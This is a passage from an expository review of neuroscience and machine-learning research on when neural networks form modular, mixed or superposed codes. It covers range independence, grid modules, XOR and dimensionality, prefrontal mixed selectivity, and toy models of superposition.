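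It isn't obvious why a linear theory should work so well here, since ReLU units can form the rectified pairs that remove the modular code's advantage. *Convex Efficient Coding* gives a partial answer for a single variable. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington allowed any nonlinear encoding of a nonnegative variable I and found that splitting it between such a pair uses the least energy if I is usually above zero. If I is often zero, the best code is a single linear channel. The switch comes when

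P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

For a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever it is present, this means it must be present less than four-sevenths of the time. The linear theory may therefore describe sparse variables better than dense ones, although nobody has shown that this result holds for several variables at once.

Researchers who design networks to separate variables reached a similar idea independently. The usual methods push the learned variables towards statistical independence, which fails on real images because the true variables are correlated, as when cows mostly stand on grass. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, required only that every combination of values be possible, even an unlikely one such as a cow on sand. They added a training penalty that takes two variables at a time and measures the largest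 gap between the combinations the network produces and the full set of combinations. Across more than 20,000 trained models, this improved a standard score of separation by up to 61% over existing methods.

Roth and colleagues impose the property through a penalty, whereas in Dorrell and colleagues' networks separation follows from saving energy. Roth and colleagues' requirement is also stricter, because a hole in the middle of the data violates it. The experiments with deleted central data suggest that, in energy-limited networks, only the outer edge of the data matters much.

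### Rhythms and grid modules

In a recurrent network the sources change over time, and the range of the data depends on the path they trace together. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves at different frequencies. Suppose one is cos t and the other is cos 2t. The fast wave is at its peak whenever the slow wave is at its peak or trough, so the data never reach the two corners where the slow wave is at an extreme and the fast wave is at its trough. The sum cos t + 0.2 cos 2t never falls below −0.8, so a neuron that carries it has a squared bias of 0.64. Separate neurons with the same weights have a total squared bias of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04.

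The same saving is available whenever one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other. If the ratio is irrational, the two waves eventually come as close as we like to every combination of values, so the corners fill in and separate neurons are the better solution. With ratios such as 3:2, the waves repeat and trace only a thin curve, but the curve gets near enough to the corners for separation. Dorrell and colleagues prove this only for waves that start in phase, and rely on numerical checks for the rest. The proofs also assume a strong penalty on the recurrent weights and a task that never ends. In a finite task, a ratio very close to a whole number has the same effect as a whole number.

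Trained networks, including nonlinear ones, followed this pattern. A recurrent ReLU network received pulses at two frequencies and had to output one wave at the sum of those frequencies and another at their difference, which requires multiplication. It kept the two output waves in separate neurons unless one frequency was a multiple of the other.

Waves are a special case, so the researchers also built a test with less regular signals. A small "teacher" network with two tanh units generated 10,000 sequences, and a "student" network with 64 ReLU units learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The researchers chose the teacher's inputs at each step to control which combinations of activity its two units produced. The student stayed modular even when those units were correlated, as long as their activity still reached all the corners of their joint range. Removing the corners made the student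 mix, and thinning them out had the same effect more slowly.

The result about frequencies may explain a feature of the brain's navigation system. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal is at one of a set of positions that form a hexagonal lattice. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review strong evidence that these cells help an animal keep track of its position as it moves. Grid cells form a handful of groups called grid modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and different modules have different lattices.

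To explain why each lattice has its own neurons, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington took model cells from two grid modules and tested whether any rotation could mix them without making some activity negative. They found such a rotation only when one lattice's frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. According to separate theories, ratios that aren't whole numbers encode position more efficiently, and with those ratios the lattices should stay in separate cells.

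### Reward and position in the entorhinal cortex

Two experiments tested whether rewards change the grid pattern. Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (*The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, 2019) trained rats to find three new food locations each day and found that many grid fields, the patches where a cell fires, moved towards the food. Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (*Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, 2019) compared recordings from rats foraging freely with recordings from a task with a learned reward location. Dorrell and colleagues read this second result as a rotation of the grid that left the cells purely spatial. On that reading, the cells mixed position with reward only in the first experiment.

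The disagreement may be smaller than this suggests. Butler and colleagues reported that the maps restructured to incorporate the learned location, and Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* described both groups as finding that reward deformed the grid. The theory explains a difference in how the maps changed, and that difference depends partly on interpretation.

Whittington and colleagues had earlier pointed to how the two experiments distributed their rewards, but their theorem required position and reward to be independent, which they weren't in either experiment. Range independence fits better. The rats in Butler and colleagues' study alternated between going to specific reward locations and foraging for randomly scattered food, so every combination of position and reward could occur, although some were much more common. In Boccara and colleagues' study, the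 possible reward sites stayed fixed for the day, which ruled out most combinations.

Dorrell and colleagues tested this explanation with a linear recurrent network that moved through a 3-by-3 room whose edges wrapped around. At the start the network received the reward's position relative to its own, and after that only its own movements (north, south, east or west). At every step it had to output its position and its displacement from the reward. In some rooms the reward was at a random place, and in others it was always at one of two fixed places. As the researchers raised the share of rooms with fixed reward places, the network kept separate neurons for position and displacement, and mixed them only when every room was of this kind.

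The switch is this abrupt because of the theory's strictest assumption, that the network reconstructs its sources perfectly. Under that assumption, a combination that occurs once in a million inputs counts as much as any other. Real networks and brains tolerate some error. In another simulation, the same researchers used four corner points and gave one of them a probability of 1%. The code was modular when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network made an error on the rare point and mixed the variables. The brain of an animal that hardly ever found food in an unusual place might also mix them. *Convex Efficient Coding* includes a version of the theorem in which errors are penalized instead of forbidden, but little research has examined how rare an extreme can be before a trained network ignores it.

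The entorhinal explanation also depends on which experiences count as the data. According to Boccara and colleagues' supplementary methods, the experimenters hid food in three randomly selected wells out of 177, and the rats had about 40 trials to learn them. Over many days, food could turn up almost anywhere. Position and reward are therefore range dependent only within a day, and the theory applies only if the cells adapt to a single day's training. The fields moved between the sessions before and after learning, which makes such fast adaptation plausible. But the evidence is modest, with 56 grid cells from four rats, and Boccara and colleagues instead proposed that the distortions help the animal remember its goals.

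A later recording study, *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, reports no influence of the goal on spatial cells in the same area, in a task where the goal zone stayed put for weeks but food appeared at random places. An earlier, similar study had found stronger firing near a permanent goal zone where the animals also got their food, and the later paper identifies the random food location as the main difference between the studies. Range independence would predict these results, so they offer it some indirect support. The paper also notes that rats in the experiment with three daily food wells ran along stereotyped paths, while its own animals took highly variable routes. The paths could have shaped the grid as much as the food did, and none of these experiments varied the range of reward locations while holding the rats' movements constant.

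## When tasks reward mixing and when they reward modules

In the energy argument, a readout only has to recover each variable. Most tasks also require the network to combine variables and act on the result, and a linear readout cannot compute some of those combinations from neurons that each encode a single variable.

### The exclusive-or problem

In the earlier example of the four corner dots, neuron 1 is on (activity 1) when the dot is on the right and off (0) when it is on the left. Neuron 2 is on when the dot is bright and off when it is dark. The network has to respond if the dot is on the right or bright, but not both. Logicians call this rule exclusive or (XOR).

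A linear readout multiplies the activities by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and responds if the total is above zero.

| Dot | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Should it respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, dark | 0 | 0 | b | No |
| Right, dark | 1 | 0 | w₁ + b | Yes |
| Left, bright | 0 | 1 | w₂ + b | Yes |
| Right, bright | 1 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ + b | No |

The two "yes" totals add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two "no" totals. But the "yes" totals must both be positive and the "no" totals must both be zero or less, so no choice of weights works.

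Rotating the code doesn't help, and neither does adding neurons that mix linearly, because any linear readout is still a weighted sum of z₁ and z₂. Adding one nonlinear neuron is enough. Suppose a third neuron computes z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), which is 1 for the dot that is both right and bright and 0 for the others. The readout z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃ then gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four dots, as the task requires.

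Neurons 1 and 2 are still pure in this solution, so XOR requires some nonlinear mixing before the readout but not a whole population of mixed neurons.

### Dimensions and classifications

There are 16 ways to sort four dots into "yes" and "no". A linear readout of the two pure neurons can produce 14 of them, all except XOR and its reverse. The share it can produce falls quickly as variables are added. Three binary variables have eight combinations of values, which can be sorted in 256 ways, and a linear readout of pure neurons can produce 104 of these. With four variables, it can produce 1,882 out of 65,536, or less than 3%.

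The reason is the code's dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which activity varies across conditions. Two pure neurons place the four dots at the corners of a square. Neuron 3 lifts one corner out of the square's plane, which adds a third dimension. In general, a linear readout can sort m conditions in every possible way only if activity varies across them in m − 1 independent directions, the maximum for m points. With binary variables, pure neurons and linear mixtures give at most one dimension per variable.

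A code with a separate neuron for every combination reaches the maximum, but it needs 1,024 neurons for ten binary variables and more than a million for twenty. It also makes learning slow, because a readout has to learn about each combination separately.

### Mixed neurons in prefrontal cortex

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for high-dimensional codes in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order for one of two kinds of test. Twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test make 24 conditions. If every neuron responded to a single aspect of the task, or to a weighted sum of aspects, the average activity could vary in at most seven directions, three for each object and one for the kind of test. Nonlinear mixing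 can raise this limit to 23.

The neurons responded to such varied mixtures that their activity looked disordered, and the code was high-dimensional. The researchers could decode every aspect of the task from the population, even after eliminating individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. This is possible because a neuron can carry information about an aspect even when its average response doesn't vary with that aspect. For example, a neuron that is on for the two XOR dots responds to half of the left dots and half of the right ones, so its average response is the same for both sides. But if you also know the brightness, you can work out the position from the neuron's response.

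When the monkeys made errors, the dimensionality collapsed. This suggests that the animals depended on the mixing, although a lapse of attention could also cause both the error and the collapse. The mouse navigation study *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* makes inattention a less likely explanation. In that task, the XOR of two cues determined which turn was rewarded, and cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about that XOR on error trials. The mice completed error trials with similar timing to correct ones, so they seem to have been engaged.

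But the comparison doesn't show that the XOR signal caused the choice. On correct trials the mouse makes the rewarded turn, so a cell that encodes only the planned turn would also carry XOR information. On error trials that cell's activity would match the mouse's mistaken choice instead of the rewarded turn.

### Codes that are mixed but still generalise

A code can be high-dimensional and still preserve relationships between conditions. Suppose neuron 3 responds at half strength, with an activity of 0.5 for the right, bright dot. The square is then only slightly bent. A position readout fitted only to the bright dots still classifies the dark dots correctly, as it does whenever neuron 3's activity is below 1. XOR remains readable too, but the readout must weight neuron 3 by −4 instead of −2, which doubles the effect of noise in that neuron.

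In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) found codes of this kind in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images at once, without any signal. The monkeys had learned that these changes happened together. After a switch, once they had experienced one image under the new rule, they responded to the others at better than chance the first time each appeared.

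Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward value and action. For each split, the researchers tested whether a linear decoder could tell the two groups apart, and they used its average accuracy over all 35 splits as a measure of dimensionality. They also tested whether a decoder fitted to some of the conditions worked on conditions left out of the fitting. They call a variable abstract if it passes this second test.

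They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before an image appeared, they could decode most of the 35 splits from each area, but few were abstract. Context and the value of the previous trial were abstract in all three areas, and the previous action was abstract only in the prefrontal areas. Average decoding accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 (chance is 0.5), significantly higher than in a simulated code with the same degree of generalisation but no bending. Neurons that responded to a single variable were rare.

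The geometry also changed within a trial. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the code for context stopped being abstract after the image appeared, although a decoder could still identify the context with about 90% accuracy. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* later reported a similar change in monkeys comparing numbers. Their prefrontal activity first combined the numbers with details such as their order, then shifted to a low-dimensional code for the decision that no longer depended on the particular numbers. So the same area can look mixed or simple depending on when the experimenter measures it.

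Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct trials with errors. Generalisation for context was significantly lower on error trials, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding of context did not differ significantly, which they take as evidence that behaviour depends on the geometry and not just on whether the information is present. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because decoding accuracy also fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, and these estimates were about three times as noisy. In the prefrontal areas, the two measures may have fallen by about the same amount.

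### How training on several tasks shapes a code

Artificial networks can develop the same combination. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. In the last hidden layer, a linear decoder averaged 0.96 accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four, but only the two splits the network had to report were abstract.

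In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi found more generally that networks trained on many tasks develop abstract codes, under both supervised and reinforcement learning, and can then learn new tasks from a few examples. One possible explanation is that each output divides the space of the same few variables with a linear boundary. A layer that represents those variables along straight directions can support all the tasks at once, whereas a layer trained for one task can discard any information that task doesn't need.

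An abstract code doesn't have to be modular, because rotating it doesn't change how well it generalises. Training on many tasks can therefore give a network a straight direction for each variable while every neuron still responds to a mixture of variables. This training doesn't produce straight directions if the tasks' rules conflict, because a linear readout can't compute XOR from two variables laid out that way.

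### Context and the dimensionality of the input

Rules that conflict across contexts are common in everyday life. A shopper should pick a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one to eat later in the week. The right choice is the XOR of ripeness and plan, so a linear rule works for either plan alone, but no single linear rule works for both.

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) uses this example to compare three codes that make the combined task linear. In the code it calls explicitly modular, each context has its own group of neurons that are nearly silent in the other context. In the implicitly modular code, each context has its own subspace, but the subspaces share neurons. The unstructured code can mix every variable with every other. As the number of variables increases, the number of dimensions grows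 proportionally in the two modular codes but exponentially in the unstructured one.

Each of these modules corresponds to a context rather than a source variable. A neuron that responds to ripeness only when the shopper wants a snack combines ripeness and plan nonlinearly. It is therefore mixed under Dorrell and colleagues' definition, even though it belongs to a clearly separate group with an obvious role.

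The network in the experiment had 600 input units and one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. Its input encoded nine binary variables: three that mattered for decisions, four that were irrelevant and two that signalled the context. In each context, the network had to answer between one and twenty yes-or-no questions, each with its own randomly chosen linear rule. The researchers varied the input from a low-dimensional version, in which each variable had its own direction, to a high-dimensional version, in which each combination of values had its own direction.

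To detect explicit modules, they counted the hidden units whose average activity was below 0.01 in one context but not in the other. To detect implicit ones, they measured how much the subspaces used in the two contexts overlapped. They compared this with the overlap from splitting the data on any other variable, since in an unstructured code every variable separates the activity in this way. Their score is the logarithm of the other variable's overlap divided by the context overlap, with negative values set to zero, so it is zero when context separates the activity no more than other variables do.

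Networks given low-dimensional input developed separate groups of neurons, whether they learned one task or many. No such groups formed with high-dimensional input, where the code was unstructured for few tasks but placed contexts in separate subspaces when the network learned more. The separate groups disappeared at a critical point as the nonlinear mixing in the input increased.

No energy penalty appears among the training settings that Johnston and Fusi list. The modules therefore probably didn't arise because large biases use energy, and their explanation is different. Splitting the stimuli by context always turns the problem into linear parts. Splitting them by another variable, such as size, works for some tasks but not others, and each new task rules out more of these alternatives. For simplified tasks that depend on one variable in each context, they calculate that the expected number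 of alternatives left after T tasks is

D pᵀ, where p = 1 − ((D − 1)/D)² + (D − 1)/(2D²)

and D is the number of variables that matter for decisions. With three such variables, p is 2/3. On average, two alternatives remain after one task and only about 0.05 after ten.

This calculation explains why more tasks favour a split by context, but not why networks with low-dimensional input form separate groups after a single task. Johnston and Fusi attribute that to learning speed. When several solutions are possible, the one learned slightly faster early in training tends to dominate, and earlier research had found that separate groups are learned fastest from low-dimensional input. With high-dimensional input, the combined task is already linear before it reaches the hidden layer, so the network doesn't need to form separate groups.

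They tested this by splitting each intermediate input into its low-dimensional and high-dimensional parts and training a separate network on each. Explicit modules began to fade at the level of mixing where the high-dimensional part became faster to learn from. Removing irrelevant variables speeds up learning from that part, and as they predicted, the modules then faded at a lower level of mixing. The outcome also depends on the learning regime, meaning how far training changes the network's initial features.

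The revised abstract of Johnston and Fusi's *When and why modular representations emerge* extends the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more broadly. Separate groups still appear only if the input is low-dimensional.

### Which code learns new contexts faster

The researchers then trained the networks on either a new task in the two familiar contexts or a third context with its own cue but the same rules as one of the old contexts. Networks learned the new task faster when their input was low-dimensional and when they had already learned many tasks. Low-dimensional input also helped networks learn the third context, and Johnston and Fusi suggest that these networks can reuse the part that already handles its rules.

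When a third context had rules unrelated to the old ones, learning was faster with the fully high-dimensional input than with the fully low-dimensional one. The old rules offered nothing useful to reuse, and an unstructured code is not organized around them. This advantage was less consistent across the intermediate settings than the advantage for related contexts.

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from the modules themselves, because the networks with separate groups always had low-dimensional input, which also makes learning easier in other ways. For example, when the researchers changed an irrelevant variable that had been constant throughout training, performance depended mainly on the input and hardly on the number of tasks. A cleaner test would compare how quickly two networks learn when they have the same input but different hidden codes.

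The theory predicts that the effect of training on a brain area depends on the input that area receives. Activity in the prefrontal cortex is often high-dimensional already, so learning one more task should produce little visible change there. Areas with simpler codes, such as the parts of visual cortex that represent faces, should change more if the task is not already linear. The theory also predicts that animals with modular codes will learn related tasks quickly but struggle with unrelated ones, while animals with unstructured codes will learn both at the same rate.

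### How specialised cortical neurons are

Neurons can respond to mixtures of variables and still fall into types. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish categorical mixing, where neurons form groups with similar mixtures, from category-free mixing, where they form no such groups. A mixed neuron that responds to ripe snacks, for example, belongs to a category.

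Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for such groups across the mouse cortex. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they used different animals, areas and tasks, so Posani and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions, all from mice doing the same task. They tested for sensory, cognitive and movement variables together. Regions with more clustering had lower-dimensional codes, but in every region a linear readout could separate the task conditions in nearly every possible way.

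Clearly specialised neurons appeared mainly in the primary sensory areas, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute for the version published in Nature in 2026. Elsewhere, responses were much more varied, and neurons rarely duplicated one another. Fusi, one of the senior researchers, says in the release that specialised neurons exist but are the exception.

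The survey is the broadest evidence so far that specialised groups are uncommon in the mouse cortex. Because all the mice did the same task, it can't show whether the task caused the mixing. The researchers say they want to study how the balance changes with the task. The survey also doesn't rule out implicit modules. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, found separate subspaces in mice that had to remember a stimulus, compare it with another and report the result after a delay. One set of subspaces handled incoming stimuli and another held memories, and the mice reused both across the stages of the task.

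### When a missing variable makes a neuron look mixed

A neuron can also look mixed because the experimenter didn't measure the variable it encodes. Suppose three variables have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A neuron encodes only the third, but the experimenter has measured only the first two. The best linear prediction of the neuron's activity gives each measured variable a weight of one third, and together they explain a third of its variance. The neuron therefore looks like a mixture of two variables, although it encodes neither. Conditioning on the third variable would reveal the mistake, but the experimenter would need to have recorded it.

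Dorrell and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network to report the displacement of three objects from a simulated animal moving around a room. In half of the rooms the objects were placed at random, and in the other half they were clustered along a random line. The objects' positions were therefore correlated, but every combination could occur. Under that condition, the researchers' range theorem predicts separate neurons for each object, and the trained network did develop them. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third were mixed.

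They suspect that this affects exploratory recordings from the entorhinal cortex, where researchers have reported neurons tuned to combinations of position, heading and speed. But they don't think it explains all of these neurons. For instance, neurons tuned to both position and velocity appear to update the grid cells' estimate of position as the animal moves.

*INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correlated behaviour makes neurons look mixed. The study used a microscope to record calcium signals, an indirect measure of firing, from neurons in the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice. It compared each neuron's signal with 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction, rearing and contact with objects. Of the recorded neurons, counted once per session, 25.8% responded to at least one variable. At first, 1,480 seemed to respond to two or more,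 but only 868 still did after the analysis accounted for relationships between the variables. Correlated behaviour therefore explained 41.4% of the apparent mixing.

That figure doesn't show what share of mixed neurons are really pure, because most of the reduction came from rules that mainly remove double counting. The rules are reasonable, and the researchers had fixed them in advance for labels that overlap. For example, freezing is a kind of rest, and the walking and running states are defined by speed, so a neuron that responds to both members of such a pair should count only once. Another rule dealt with neurons that responded to both a position and a zone of the arena.

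For 260 pairs of related variables that the rules didn't settle, Pospelov and colleagues tested whether the neuron's response to each variable persisted after accounting for the other. Both responses persisted in 92.7% of these pairs. In this most direct test, mixing was usually real, at least with respect to the measured variables, but the method can't detect an unmeasured variable like Dorrell and colleagues' third object.

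The 868 neurons are about 11% of the selective ones, but 4.5% would have appeared mixed even in a simulation where each neuron had only one true preference. This is far less mixing than in Bernardi and colleagues' recordings, which included the hippocampus and contained few neurons selective for one variable. Task demands may explain part of the difference, since the monkeys had to combine an image with a hidden context and the mice only had to explore. But the species and the recording methods also differed. Pospelov and colleagues note that calcium imaging shows less mixed selectivity than electrodes do because it is slower. They also counted a response only if it passed a strict threshold, so a neuron with one strong preference and several weak ones would have appeared to have only one.

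## How a shortage of neurons produces superposition

The range theorem assumes that a layer has more neurons than sources. A layer with fewer neurons than useful features has to drop some of them or store them in superposition. Elhage and colleagues built the toy model that most researchers now use to study this tradeoff. They note that the idea of superposition predates their paper and is close to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. But they knew of no earlier work that had clearly demonstrated superposition in a neural network.

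### The toy model

The input is a list of M artificial features, x₁ to x_M. Each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and nonzero with probability 1 − S (its frequency). When it is nonzero, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features are artificial because nobody has a list of the true features of images or text.

The network compresses this list into n hidden units, with n smaller than M, and then tries to restore it:

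h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden layer stores feature i along the direction W_i, which is column i of the matrix W. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction. The reading for feature i is |W_i|²x_i plus an interference term (W_i · W_j)x_j for every other active feature j. The bias b can set the output for a feature the network doesn't store to that feature's average, and a slightly negative bias removes small amounts of interference.

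Training minimises the average of

Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, a number that sets how heavily errors on that feature count.

Without the ReLU, a network stores only as many features as it has hidden units, because storing more never lowers the loss. It keeps the most important features, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two hidden units, it stored only the two most important features if all five were usually active. When the features were active less often, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. In a larger example, the overlap began with the least important features and spread to the most important ones.

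The ReLU makes this possible by removing negative interference. When only one feature is active, any other feature whose direction points away from the active feature's direction gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to the correct value, zero.

The hidden units in this model have no activation function, so their axes are not privileged, and rotating W does not change the model's output. The model therefore predicts how directions overlap but not what single neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden units, and there the features lined up with neurons. Each neuron stored one feature when features were common, and neurons stored several as features became rarer. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron. The weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU does not help with the task, so training shifts the units into the positive range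 when possible, where they behave linearly.

### Two features in one unit

Suppose a picture contains a cat with probability p and, independently, a bicycle with the same probability. The network has one hidden unit and must report whether each object is present (1) or absent (0), and both objects are equally important.

The network can devote the unit to the cat. Its output for the cat is then always right, and its best constant output for the bicycle is the bicycle's average, p. The expected squared error is p(1 − p), the variance of an on-off feature.

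It can also store both with opposite signs, as h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ stands for the cat and f₂ for the bicycle. The outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Picture | Probability | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both are present, so sharing the unit gives an expected error of 2p². Devoting the unit to the cat gives an expected error of p(1 − p), which is larger when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 without it. At p = 0.4, the errors are 0.32 and 0.24.

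The value 1/3 depends on which two codes we compare. Shi and colleagues work through the same case but let the network output zero for the feature it drops. That raises the error of the dedicated code to p, and sharing then wins up to p = 1/2. We can also improve the shared code. When h is 0, the picture contains either neither object or both, and a small positive bias on the outputs hedges between these possibilities. With the best bias, and weights reduced to match, the shared code's error is

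2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This is less than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2. At p = 0.4 it is about 0.22. A fully optimised network should therefore start sharing at somewhat higher frequencies than the simple calculation suggests.

The shared code depends on the nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. An experimenter who tested this unit with a linear probe might conclude that the unit hardly represents the bicycle, even though the network's output for the bicycle is almost always correct.

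If the two objects are not independent, the shared code's error is twice the probability that they appear together, so it is zero if they never do. As in the earlier examples with missing corners, a combination that never occurs favors mixing. Elhage and colleagues found the same tendency in trained networks. Features that exclude each other tended to share a dimension with opposite signs. Features that occur together had directions at right angles if the network had enough dimensions, and similar directions if it didn't. With even fewer dimensions, the network stored only their sum.

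### The phase diagram

Now let errors on the bicycle count I times as much as errors on the cat. Dropping the bicycle costs I × p(1 − p), dropping the cat costs p(1 − p), and sharing the unit without a bias costs (1 + I)p². The best choice depends on both importance and frequency:

| Importance of the bicycle | Share the unit if p is below | Otherwise store |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | Only the cat |
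| 0.5 | 0.25 | Only the cat |
| 1 | 0.33 | Either one |
| 2 | 0.25 | Only the bicycle |
| 10 | 0.08 | Only the bicycle |

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training networks with two features and one hidden unit. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the features' frequency from 100% down to 1%. Their map has three regions, in which the hidden unit represents only the first feature, only the second, or both in superposition. They call it a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Their features vary in strength, so the boundaries differ from those in the table, but in both cases two solutions have equal loss at a boundary, and the best weights jump from one solution to the other there.

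The trained networks broadly matched this calculation, but their phase diagram shows only the solutions that training reached. Shi and colleagues mention another outcome, which Tom McGrath described in a comment on the original paper. If both features are common and important, the two weights can settle at about 0.71 each, so the unit stores the features' sum.

Incomplete training can also make superposition look more common than it is. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 hidden units and between one and eight features per unit. With 20 features, each could have had its own dimension, but in the first run about 82% of them appeared to be in superposition when they were active 1% of the time, because the networks hadn't trained for long enough. With more features per unit, superposition became dominant at lower levels of sparsity.

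### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important, equally frequent features and 30 hidden units. To see how much room each feature received, they calculated

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. D_i is 1 if the feature has a dimension to itself and 0 if the network ignores it. The values between clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement of directions.

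| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. A network can contain many shapes at right angles to each other, so that each feature interferes only with others in the same shape.

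The D values can never add up to more than the number of hidden units. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that their sum nearly reaches this limit in trained toy models. It proved that if the sum does reach the limit, the features must divide into groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the particular shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model. Shi and colleagues support this view, noting that a related model with a different loss tends to form one large overlapping block where the original forms small shapes.

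These arrangements work only for sparse inputs. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) give the example of storing red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so white has the same code as black. A dark red with a third of full red and no green or blue has the same code as a salmon with full red and two thirds of full green and full blue. No decoder can tell the colours in either pair apart. If every colour contains at most two of the three primaries, each colour has its own code.

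Interference also makes a network easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors.

### How abrupt the change is

In these small models, a slight change in the data can abruptly change how the network arranges its features. For example, if one of five features arranged in a pentagon becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and stores the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

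Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used methods from statistical physics to study the toy model with thousands of features. They trained it on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time, and varied the number of hidden units. Narrow networks stored some features at nearly equal strength and barely represented the rest, even though all the features had the same statistics. As the hidden layer became wider, the share of stored features rose continuously to 100%.

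So the overall change is gradual. Individual features may still switch abruptly, since few features in the narrow networks were partly stored. Guo and colleagues call the point where the network first stores every feature a phase transition because the loss depends on width differently on either side of it. They use the term in the sense physicists use for continuous changes.

Networks on both sides of this transition have superposition, since at every width tested they stored more features than they had hidden units. Guo and colleagues show why with a more general form of the cat-and-bicycle calculation. If features are rare and independent, a network without overlap can always lower its loss by storing one more feature opposite an existing one. The benefit is proportional to the features' frequency, while the added interference is proportional to the square of that frequency.

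The width at which the network stores everything grows roughly as

E log(M/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For their main experiment, this is about 265 units, multiplied by a constant they don't fix. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, but the interference from storing it grows with E and shrinks as the layer gets wider. The critical width is where the two costs are similar. If some features are more frequent than others, the network stores the frequent ones first and gives them more room, and it has to be wider before it stores the rarest.

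Above the critical width, the loss falls approximately in inverse proportion to width. Shi and colleagues report that an earlier comparison with open-weight language models found a similar relationship, with an exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. This is encouraging for the toy model, although causes other than interference could produce such a curve.

### How many features a layer can store

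Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many neurons a layer needs if a separate linear readout must recover each feature to within a fixed error. With M possible features and at most k active at once, about k² log M neurons are enough. They also proved that no arrangement can work with far fewer, even if each readout has a bias and an activation function.

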